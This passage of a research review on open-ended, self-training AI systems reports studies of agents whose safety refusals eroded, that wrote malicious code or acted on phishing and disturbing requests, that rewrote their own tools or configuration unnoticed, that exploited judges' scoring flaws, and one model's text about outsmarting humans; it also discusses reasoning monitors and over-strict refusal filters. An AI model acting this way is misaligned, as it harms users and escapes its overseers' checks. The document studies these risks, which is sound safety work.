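A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested the ratings against results. Each of 43 researchers carried out an idea from the earlier study and wrote a short paper about it. They chose their preferred topics but were randomly assigned a human or an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

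The table gives the average scores for the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, again from 1 to 10. The last column shows how much more the scores fell for AI ideas than for human ideas.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
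| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

All four differences in the last column are statistically significant. Reviewers may judge a finished paper more strictly than a proposal, but this applied to both groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but none of these gaps is significant when each idea is counted once. The evidence that AI ideas lost their advantage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that human ideas were better.

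Part of the explanation is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the papers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, needed too many resources to run or lacked an important comparison. Some AI ideas also included work that couldn't be done in a three-month project, and one relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model to rate the answers instead, and a reviewer of the paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but the main result held without those ideas.

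A system that chose projects by their early scores would have favoured the AI ideas, even though their final scores were lower on average than those of the human ideas. Within each group, early and final overall scores were only weakly correlated (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas). With so few ideas, these figures can't rule out a moderate relationship, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker.

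Ratings of finished work are unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

People still rely on early ratings because they are quick to collect. Reviewing a proposal took about 32 minutes, and carrying out the idea took nearly 200 times as long. When a task takes little time or compute to try, as with a short Lean proof, a system can let the learner attempt it and measure the result. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the outcomes of past projects to predict which new ideas will work, and using its predictions to filter ideas or to reward the system that writes them. Using the predictions as a reward would give that system the same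 incentive to exploit the judge's errors that proposers have in self-play.

All of the human and AI ideas were about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The results may differ for newer models or for research that needs large experiments.

### Who sets the questions in 2026

AI systems now do much more of the work of research, but people still choose most of the questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people at the company set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. It also announces that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

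OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence about who influences the choice of questions, because choosing a question takes far fewer words than writing the code to answer it. One suggestion from an agent could determine the direction of weeks of experiments but make up very little of the output. OpenAI also took these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

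Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do when people supply the question but leave the approach open. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in tabular data that could mislead a model. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising methods. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper on each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

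The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' first ideas. They were much worse at deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Each started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the test failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

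These failures complicate the lesson from Si and colleagues' follow-up. Trying an idea tests it better than rating it only if the trial is good enough to show the idea's value. A system that runs a quick, weak experiment can reject a promising question and store the failure in its archive, and later choices will build on that mistake.

Feedback from AI reviewers didn't make the projects succeed. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the weaknesses that the human experts later criticised. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that, because both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate.

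The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to show how agents perform across AI research. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't confined to one model.

### Misuse and late value

None of the scores in these studies measures whether someone could misuse a finding. The AI Scientist scores ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Si and colleagues' form for finished projects includes questions about novelty, excitement, soundness, effectiveness and code quality, but none about harm. A new prompt that made language models ignore their safeguards could score well on every item. Bayesian surprise would give the same reward to a finding about which bank customers are easiest to deceive and an equally unexpected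 finding about how to protect them.

OpenAI's safety filter rejected a few of AutoDiscovery's requests as possible breaches of the company's usage policy, mostly when the data involved race or gender. One rejected request described a chart of how often people of different ages and cultures followed the majority. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these rejections to overly strict safety training. Such a filter responds to the content of a request, so it can block a harmless analysis or miss a harmful use of the result.

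The ratings also favour projects whose value is visible early. Reviewers in the follow-up spent less than an hour on each project, soon after researchers had finished it. For the excitement score, they predicted the work's influence, but nobody has yet compared those predictions with what happened later. A project that fails to beat existing methods gets a low effectiveness score, even if its data or code later makes a better project possible. As with Picbreeder's less popular pictures, a system can easily keep such results in its archive, but it still has to choose which ones deserve more work.

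Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because Shi and Evans found in 2023 that research combining topics and sources in surprising ways tends to have more impact. But that study examined published papers, whereas AutoDiscovery measures how one result changes a model's belief. Researchers could test whether a model's surprise also predicts impact by giving it hypotheses whose results appeared after its training data ended, then comparing its surprise at each result with how often later papers cited that result.

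## What training on self-chosen tasks does to safety

Rating a task for interest, usefulness or harm doesn't measure how the learner behaves after training on it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured that behavior by sending harmful requests to models before and after they trained on tasks that AI systems had generated. The models gave fewer safe answers after training. The researchers call it misevolution when an agent's efforts to improve itself make it behave in undesirable or harmful ways.

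### Before and after training

Three of the systems they tested generate their own training tasks:

- Absolute Zero uses one model to write and solve Python tasks, and rewards it for writing tasks that it solves only some of the time.
- AgentGen uses a language model to write a varied set of simulated environments, along with planning tasks for each. An agent then trains on sequences of actions from those tasks.
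- SEAgent learns to operate ordinary computer programs. A component called the curriculum generator sets harder tasks as the agent improves, based on what it can do and where it recently failed.

None of them used a judge to predict how a task would affect the learner's safety.

To test Absolute Zero, Shao and colleagues compared the models that Zhao and colleagues had released with the Qwen2.5 models that the training started from. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench about 21,000. On these three benchmarks, an AI judge read each answer, and the score is the percentage counted as safe. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code, and the score is the percentage that the model clearly refused. The table shows the scores before and after training.

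| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| 14B general | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| 7B coding | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coding | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell after training. Some of the smaller falls could be due to chance, such as the 7B general model's drop from 256 to 238 safe answers on HarmBench. But SALAD-Bench has so many requests that chance can't plausibly explain falls of 6 to 9 points. The HEx-PHI scoring is lenient, because the judge grades answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as unsafe. An answer with explicitly prohibited content can get a 4 and count as safe.

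Part of the fall may reflect greater competence. Absolute Zero starts from base models, which haven't been fine-tuned to act as assistants. A base model may respond to a harmful request with something useless, which a judge can count as safe. Training could make that response more useful without weakening any tendency to refuse. This is less of a problem with RedCode-Gen, where useless code doesn't count as a refusal. The 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and 1 afterwards.

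AgentGen's model also became less safe on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 cases in which an agent acts in a simulated environment. The model started as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which, unlike the base models, had already received assistant training.

SEAgent started from UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model that could already use a computer. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. It completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHAs, which check that a user is human. In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, and the trained agent opened an image editor and began the work.

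The SEAgent figures are less precise than they look. For phishing emails, 55.6% before training fits 5 cases out of 9 and 72.7% afterwards fits 8 out of 11, so the number of cases scored seems to have changed. The plain average of the ten categories matches the reported total before training, but afterwards the average is 53.3% and the reported total is 55.3%.

The trained agent was also much better at ordinary work. For example, its success rate in a word processor rose from 4.4% to 31.8%. An agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones, but greater skill is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4o separately judged whether the agent intended the unsafe action, and this measure also worsened in most categories.

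### A gradual loss and a partial repair

To find out when the loss occurs, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps on both 7B models and repeated the HarmBench test every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually. A developer could miss such a decline by comparing each result only with the previous one. A 7-point fall spread evenly over 20 tests would mean only one or two fewer safe answers out of 400 each time. Comparing each result with the original model's would reveal the change much sooner.

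Performance scores would not have shown the decline in safety either. The 7B coding model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 54.0% to 72.6% as the model became less safe.

After self-training made the 7B general model less safe, the researchers tried to repair it with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. Training on 1,000 pairs from an existing safety dataset raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. This recovered about 70% of the loss but left the model below its original 64.0%. The repair also required human supervision, outside data and extra computing time, and a system that kept training itself might need repairing repeatedly.

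### Harmless tasks and weaker refusals

Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from Absolute Zero's self-play and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly unsafe content. This is the most important finding for task selection, because a judge that rejected only harmful tasks would have had almost nothing to reject, and the learner would probably have lost about as much safety as it did without the judge.

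That is a prediction, because the study had no safety judge. The results show what can happen without safety feedback on tasks, but they do not show that such feedback fails. A judge could also check for things other than harmful content, such as whether the tasks include any practice in declining requests.

Absolute Zero gave the learner no practice at refusing. Zhao and colleagues gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. Every task called for an answer, so it could only lose reward by declining. This may have weakened the learner's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but Shao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

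To test whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible, they collected the problems that the learner had solved correctly during self-play and fine-tuned the original 7B coding model to reproduce the solutions.

| Version of the 7B coding model | Safe answers on HarmBench, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Original | 282 (70.5%) |
| After self-play with reinforcement learning | 254 (63.5%) |
| After fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 209 (52.25%) |

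Fine-tuning on the same harmless material caused a larger loss of safety than self-play did. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to do well at the tasks may be a main cause. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, fine-tuning used only correct solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also used failed attempts. But the experiment shows that safety can depend heavily on how a learner trains, even when the tasks come from the same source.

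The loss of safety may therefore have little to do with who chose the tasks. Shao and colleagues cite two 2024 papers led by Xiangyu Qi, which report that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training can be so shallow that later training for other abilities easily overwrites it.

Separating the two effects requires training a copy of the same model for just as long on tasks chosen by people. Shao and colleagues compare each self-trained model with its own starting point and report no such control. A rough version would be easy to run because suitable models already exist. Zhao and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's performance with that of models other groups had trained from the same 7B general model on curated mathematics problems, including SimpleRL-Zoo (8,500 problems) and Open-Reasoner-Zero (57,000). Testing these two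 on HarmBench would show whether their safety declined too, although differences in training methods would make the comparison inexact.

If human-chosen tasks caused the same loss of safety, misevolution in these models would mostly be a known side effect of further training. It would still matter for open-ended systems, which are meant to keep training with little supervision. Shao and colleagues point out that developers have less control over the data in such systems, which makes it harder to mix in safety examples.

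### One alarming passage

Zhao and colleagues found that a version of Absolute Zero that started from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning. In the example they quote, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend more research on safety-aware training.

A single passage shows that a trained model can produce such text, but not that self-chosen tasks caused it or that the model had adopted the goal. Language models learn from human writing, including science fiction, and this was one of the weaker models in the study, so the passage may be confused output.

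Better evidence would come from having readers count such passages in a large sample without knowing which model wrote each one. The sample would need to include outputs from the original Llama model and from a version trained on human-chosen problems. Zhao and colleagues already had a suitable comparison model, because SimpleRL-Zoo also trained Llama-3.1-8B on curated problems. They compared the two trained models on coding and mathematics and found similar average scores (19.2 for Absolute Zero and 20.5 for SimpleRL-Zoo).

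### Habits that persist without retraining

Shao and colleagues' most striking result comes from SE-Agent, a coding system unrelated to the similarly named SEAgent. SE-Agent keeps notes on strategies that worked and adds them to later prompts, without changing the underlying model. After three rounds on 50 software problems, its refusal rate for malicious requests on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

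The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a fixed benchmark, so this result isn't evidence about self-chosen tasks. The prompt also gained both the notes and an instruction to use past strategies to help complete the task. A control with the same instruction and unrelated notes would show how much the notes mattered. When the researchers told the model to treat its memories only as references, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%.

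*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for finding habits that are useful in one task and unsafe in a later one. In one example, feedback on an early task leads a personal assistant to add a rule to its own instructions. The rule helps with that task, but later causes the assistant to share access information that the recipient doesn't need.

The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks, set in the files of a fictional person. During the first five tasks of a sequence, the assistant may rewrite one part of itself (its instructions, its memory or its tools). The last five are safety tests, which it takes with rewriting switched off. It can complete each test without doing anything unsafe. A second copy of the assistant, which never rewrites itself, takes the same tests. The model's weights don't change in either copy.

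With three language models, this gave 720 final tests. The researchers had also tried many other versions of the tests while looking for failures, and the last row of the table includes them all.

| | Assistant that rewrites itself | Assistant that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task in the final tests | 340 of 720 (47.2%) | 257 of 720 (35.7%) |
| Failed on safety in the final tests | 316 of 720 (43.9%) | 0 of 720 |
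| Failed on safety across all versions tried | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) |

The zero reflects how Das and colleagues selected the tests. They started with tests that the unchanging assistant had passed, then revised the wording up to five times to find versions that only the self-rewriting assistant would fail. Across all versions, the gap in safety failures is 8 points rather than 44. Even the 8-point gap may overstate the difference in ordinary use, because it comes from a search for one kind of failure.

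The self-rewriting assistant alone failed 514 test versions, and the unchanging one alone failed 242. Das and colleagues report very small p-values for the difference. But many versions are revisions of the same test rather than independent trials, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

In SEABench, the researchers' software, not the assistant, wrote and chose the tasks. It favoured early tasks that caused the assistant to make a lasting change relevant to the unsafe behaviour under test. The results show that a series of individually ordinary requests can produce unsafe habits, but because of how the tasks were chosen, they can't show how often a system that chose its own tasks would develop them.

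The failure rate was 55.8% when the assistant could rewrite its tools, 38.8% when it could rewrite its instructions, and 37.1% when it could rewrite its memory. One rewritten tool removed sensitive details only on request instead of by default. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and blocks suspicious answers. In a test with the model Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changes to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

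### Why safe behaviour may not carry over

An open-ended learner keeps moving to new tasks, so its safety also depends on whether safe behaviour on old tasks extends to new ones. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks than the ability to perform them.

Their explanation is that the safe way to do a task can change more sharply from one task to the next. Suppose a drone has to fly to one of two neighbouring houses. The direct routes are almost the same. But if a no-fly zone lies in the way, the best safe route to one house may pass to the left of the zone, and the best safe route to the other may pass to the right. Learning one safe route then helps little with learning the other.

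Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a standard problem in control theory, in which a controller steers a system despite disturbances. Each task specifies which deviations to penalise most, and each task has a best controller. The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the best controller for a given change in the task. A larger constant usually makes the relationship harder to learn from examples. Under certain conditions, they show that

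Lipschitz constant with safety / Lipschitz constant without safety ≥ α³ / (a × (2 + 4b²r))

Here, a measures how strongly the system's current state affects its next state, b measures how strongly the controller's actions affect it, and r is larger when the penalty on actions is smaller. The last term, α, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the extreme values of the other quantities line up.

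Suppose α, b and r are all 1. If a is 0.05, the right-hand side is 1 / (0.05 × 6), or about 3.3, so the best safe controller can change at least 3.3 times as sharply as the best controller without safety requirements. If a is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that safety is harder to learn. But in the researchers' numerical tests, the ratio was consistently above 1, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

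They also trained learners to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In one setting, the learners flew a simulated quadcopter. In another, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, copied how GPT-5.2 handled customer records. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had instructions to avoid risky actions and to warn users about problems such as invalid email addresses. The table shows how much the learner's actions differed from its teacher's. The numbers are comparable only within each setting.

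| Setting | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

With customer records, the two learners did about equally well on practised tasks, but the one with the safe teacher did much worse on new ones. The error measures how far the learner differs from its teacher, so it doesn't show how many of the learner's actions were dangerous.

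These learners copied a teacher on tasks the researchers had chosen, and the study didn't cover learning by trial and error. Still, it suggests that if developers of open-ended systems check safety only on tasks the learner has practised, they could overestimate how safe it will be on the tasks it chooses next.

### The same learner with and without a safety judge

To measure what a safety judge contributes, researchers would need to train copies of the same learner with and without it on the same computing budget, as with a principle-based veto. Another copy, trained on human-chosen tasks of similar difficulty, would show how much safety is lost through training in general. A further reason to include this copy comes from a 2026 study by Goel and colleagues, cited by Das and colleagues, in which benign fine-tuning made language models worse at respecting privacy.

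Absolute Zero's coding exercises would be a poor setting for this experiment. If almost every task is harmless, a judge that vetoes harmful ones will rarely reject anything, so the two copies will receive nearly the same training. Computer use or network security would be more informative, because some of the proposed tasks would be harmful. The experiment could also include a judge that sees the learner's latest safety scores and adds tasks the learner should decline.

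The finished learners would have to be tested on many requests. Suppose a judge halved the 7B coding model's loss on HarmBench, from 7 points to 3.5. With 400 requests, two equally safe models typically differ by about 3.3 points by chance, so the benefit would be hard to detect. With SALAD-Bench's 21,000 requests, the typical chance difference is about 0.4 points, and halving the loss there would reduce it by 4.7 points. Results can also vary between training runs, so each version would need to be trained several times.

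*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) still lists trustworthy self-play as a direction for future research. *ANCHOR* comes closest to the experiment described here, but its rules and AI reviewer acted on the learner's answers as well as its tasks. Shao and colleagues, Das and colleagues, and Slutzky and colleagues did not run the comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

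## Why judges lose accuracy as the system optimises and explores

A judge that does well in tests at the start of training can become less accurate as the system runs, because optimisation favours the tasks the judge overrates and exploration produces tasks unlike those in the tests. A judge may also have shared the proposer's mistakes from the start, so that neither model detects them. These problems need different remedies. For example, adding judges reduces random errors but does little about an error they all make.

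### Optimisation finds the errors

Zhang and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They expect any judge of interestingness to show faults once a system optimises against it.

This can happen even if the system never trains its proposer, because choosing the highest-scoring task is already a form of optimisation. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 candidate tasks. Their true worth has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true worth plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve, the highest score is about 7.25 on average. The expected worth of the task that gets it is

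expected worth = score × worth variance / (worth variance + error variance) = 7.25 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 1.45

The other 5.8 points are error. The best task in the pool is typically worth about 3.2, but the judge's errors usually hide it.

The chosen task is still better than average, and with errors of this kind, a larger pool gives a better choice. This changes if a few tasks exploit a flaw in the judge. Suppose one task in 200 contains a phrase that always earns 15 points, although these tasks are worth no more than average. The table shows the expected worth of the top-scoring task.

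| Number of candidates | Random errors only | Random errors and the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.01 |

The chance that a pool includes a task with the phrase rises from 5% with 10 tasks to near certainty with 1,000, and that task gets the top score. The top score keeps rising as the pool grows, so the scores alone don't reveal the problem.

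In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models, the large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The human ratings in Bradley and colleagues' study of AI-written texts fit this pattern, because they stopped tracking the AI scores among the highest-scoring texts.

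More capable judges have fewer flaws to exploit, but still have some. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether harmless padding swayed language models judging answers. Its measure of this bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax, a stronger model. A proposer trained against the stronger judge might still earn extra reward by padding its task descriptions.

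Training the proposer also makes the problem worse over time. In the example above, one task in 200 contains the phrase, no matter how many tasks the system considers. But a proposer rewarded for high scores would learn to use the phrase more often, much as the proposer in Self-Guided Self-Play learned to write "or" problems when it was rewarded only for difficulty.

One remedy is to select less strictly by score. About 5 of the 100 highest-scoring tasks contain the phrase, so picking at random from those 100 instead of taking the top one raises the expected worth from 0.01 to about 0.75. But if the judge had no such flaw, the same change would lower the expected worth from 1.45 to 0.78. A developer has to choose between these rules without knowing which flaws the judge has.

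Another is to average several judges. Averaging four judges whose errors are random and independent would halve the standard deviation of the error and raise the expected worth from 1.45 to 2.29. But averaging doesn't help if the phrase fools all four.

Developers can also retrain the judge on new human labels, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The labels are most useful when they cover the tasks the judge currently rates highest. In the example, a person who reads the top 50 tasks sees all five that contain the phrase, whereas a random sample of 50 has a 23% chance of including at least one. Retraining may remove that flaw, but the system then optimises against the new judge, so people have to repeat the check.

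### Exploration goes beyond the judge's tests

Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing artefacts that are novel and learnable to an observer. Sheth and colleagues use this definition to argue that approving a system's early output can't guarantee the safety of its later output. Part of their argument follows from the definition, and part depends on assumptions about harm.

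Suppose a judge stops learning at time t. Its loss on a task measures how badly it predicts that task from what it knew at time t. The novelty condition is that, for any later task, the system will eventually produce another for which

expected loss on the even later task > expected loss on the later task

If a higher loss means that the judge gave the task a lower probability, as it does with common loss functions, the system will always eventually produce tasks that are less predictable to this judge. This conclusion requires no assumption about harm. However, most tasks could still be familiar, and the unfamiliar ones could take a long time to appear.

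To connect unfamiliar tasks with dangerous ones, Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm. A task's estimated risk is the harm the judge expects from it, given what the judge knew at time t. The judge approves a task if this risk is no higher than a threshold, ε. Early approval fails to carry over when

estimated risk of an earlier task ≤ ε, but estimated risk of a later task > ε

Novelty alone doesn't imply that this will ever happen. A system that composed ever more surprising piano pieces could meet the definition forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a similar condition about human values can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

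Both risks in the condition are also the judge's own estimates. The condition therefore describes later tasks that the judge would consider too risky, and a judge that checked every task could still reject them. A task with a low estimated risk and a high actual risk is more dangerous. To predict such tasks, the argument must also assume that judges are worse at recognising danger in unfamiliar tasks.

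That assumption is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Si and colleagues found, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at picking out accepted conference papers than at matching experts' ratings of untried ideas, but those tests measured quality rather than danger.

A developer can test the judge only on tasks that already exist. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen early tasks. If its true error rate on such tasks were 1%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.99^300), so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this result applies only to tasks from the same source. If the system has since moved from collecting wood to writing network software, the developer still knows little about the judge's current error rate.

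The learnability half of the definition supports updating the judge, because an observer that has studied more of the system's history predicts later artefacts better. A single update isn't enough, because the novelty condition applies to the updated judge as soon as it stops learning. Better prediction also may not help the judge recognise harm, since it could learn what kind of task to expect next without learning which of those tasks are dangerous.

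Sheth and colleagues also suggest slowing exploration by limiting how much each artefact may differ from the last. This gives people time to update the judge, but small differences can accumulate. If each task may differ from the previous one by 0.1 on some scale, 50 tasks can take the system 5 units from where it started. The system could instead limit each task's distance from a fixed set of tasks that people have approved. That would cap the total drift, but the system could not explore past the limit until people approved more tasks.

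A system can also drift by changing its own instructions. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A check of the agent before the job started would have been out of date by the next day.

### Control and creativity

Restricting exploration may also prevent useful discoveries. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares two hypothetical societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The first society might publish a better way to make biological weapons, and the second might make hardly any progress. The paper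 uses this example to illustrate that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation with the greatest benefit and the least risk.

They also explain why an open-ended system is harder to control than an ordinary one. A designer has an ideal objective, such as a robot with useful and safe skills, and gives the search explicit incentives, such as a judge's score. In ordinary machine learning, the incentive usually matches the objective directly, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about what will eventually lead to good results. If the guess is poor, a judge could apply its instructions perfectly and still steer the system badly.

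The trained agent may then develop incentives of its own. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people acquired desires that only roughly serve those ends. For example, they use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such departures can be desirable, since a society that cared only about reproduction would largely lose justice, love and intellectual life. If so, binding an agent tightly to its original incentives could prevent something valuable. But people approve of their own departures by human standards, and the example gives no reason to expect that an artificial agent's departures would meet those standards.

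Whether designers can steer such a system depends partly on how predictable it is. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying whether evolution produces similar results when it starts again, for example in Australia's long isolation from other continents. They describe the evidence so far as mixed.

Hughes and colleagues emphasize the benefits of steering more. They argue that a system needs direction to be useful as well as safe, though they consider it an open problem to direct one effectively without making it less open-ended. A system free to explore all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems, and one exploring proteins might find only useless ones. On this view, a judge that rejects "collect 7 wood" makes the system more creative because it frees time for better tasks. Steering does harm when the judge rejects a task that looks pointless but is a stepping stone to useful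 ones.

Hughes and colleagues add that the system should bring unexpected and possibly important artefacts to people's attention. A filter that only accepts or rejects tasks doesn't do this. One way to start would be to send people the tasks that are hardest for the judge to predict, which would also show where the judge most needs new labels.

### Models with similar taste

If a proposer keeps generating the same few ideas and the judge rates them highly, the system may explore a narrow range of tasks and still receive good scores. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests with no single right answer, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were using an embedding model, with 1 as the highest similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average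 similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they tend to be similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Without a comparison with people answering the same requests, it is also hard to tell whether the models are unusually repetitive.

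The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. In Jiang and colleagues' plot, the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% mentioned a river, while the rest made many less common comparisons. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Changing a proposer's prompt might therefore widen its range of tasks, although neither study tested this.

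Jiang and colleagues also examined how well models rate answers, which is closer to a judge's job. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models, reward models and prompted judges. The models' scores tracked the human averages less closely when people disagreed about an answer, and when the answers were of similar quality. Schaeffer and colleagues' critique doesn't cover this result.

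Some of the drop in correlation is unavoidable, because when answers are almost equally good, random variation is large relative to the real differences between them. Having a second group of people rate the same answers would show how much of the drop is specific to models. For task selection, the result still suggests caution about using a single verdict for a task on which people disagree.

### When the proposer and judge make the same mistake

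Suppose the same language model proposes and judges tasks for a household robot, and it has not learned that mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas. It may propose cleaning the sink with both because using both sounds thorough, then approve the task for the same reason.

A good test result could hide this problem. Suppose a model recognises 95% of the dangerous tasks in a test written by people and, when proposing tasks, never writes one it recognises as dangerous. Any dangerous task it does write must then be one it doesn't recognise. A judge with the same knowledge would catch none of these tasks, despite scoring 95% on the test. Real models' answers vary with the prompt and between attempts, so the judge would probably catch some. But its accuracy on tasks written by people would still overstate its accuracy on tasks written by the model.

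*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a judge and the model it assesses as independent verification. Two models can agree because each reasoned correctly, because both saw the same test questions in training, or because their training methods were similar. Comparing their mistakes is more informative than counting how often they agree.

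*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions with how often they would by chance. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so shared training isn't the only possible explanation. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

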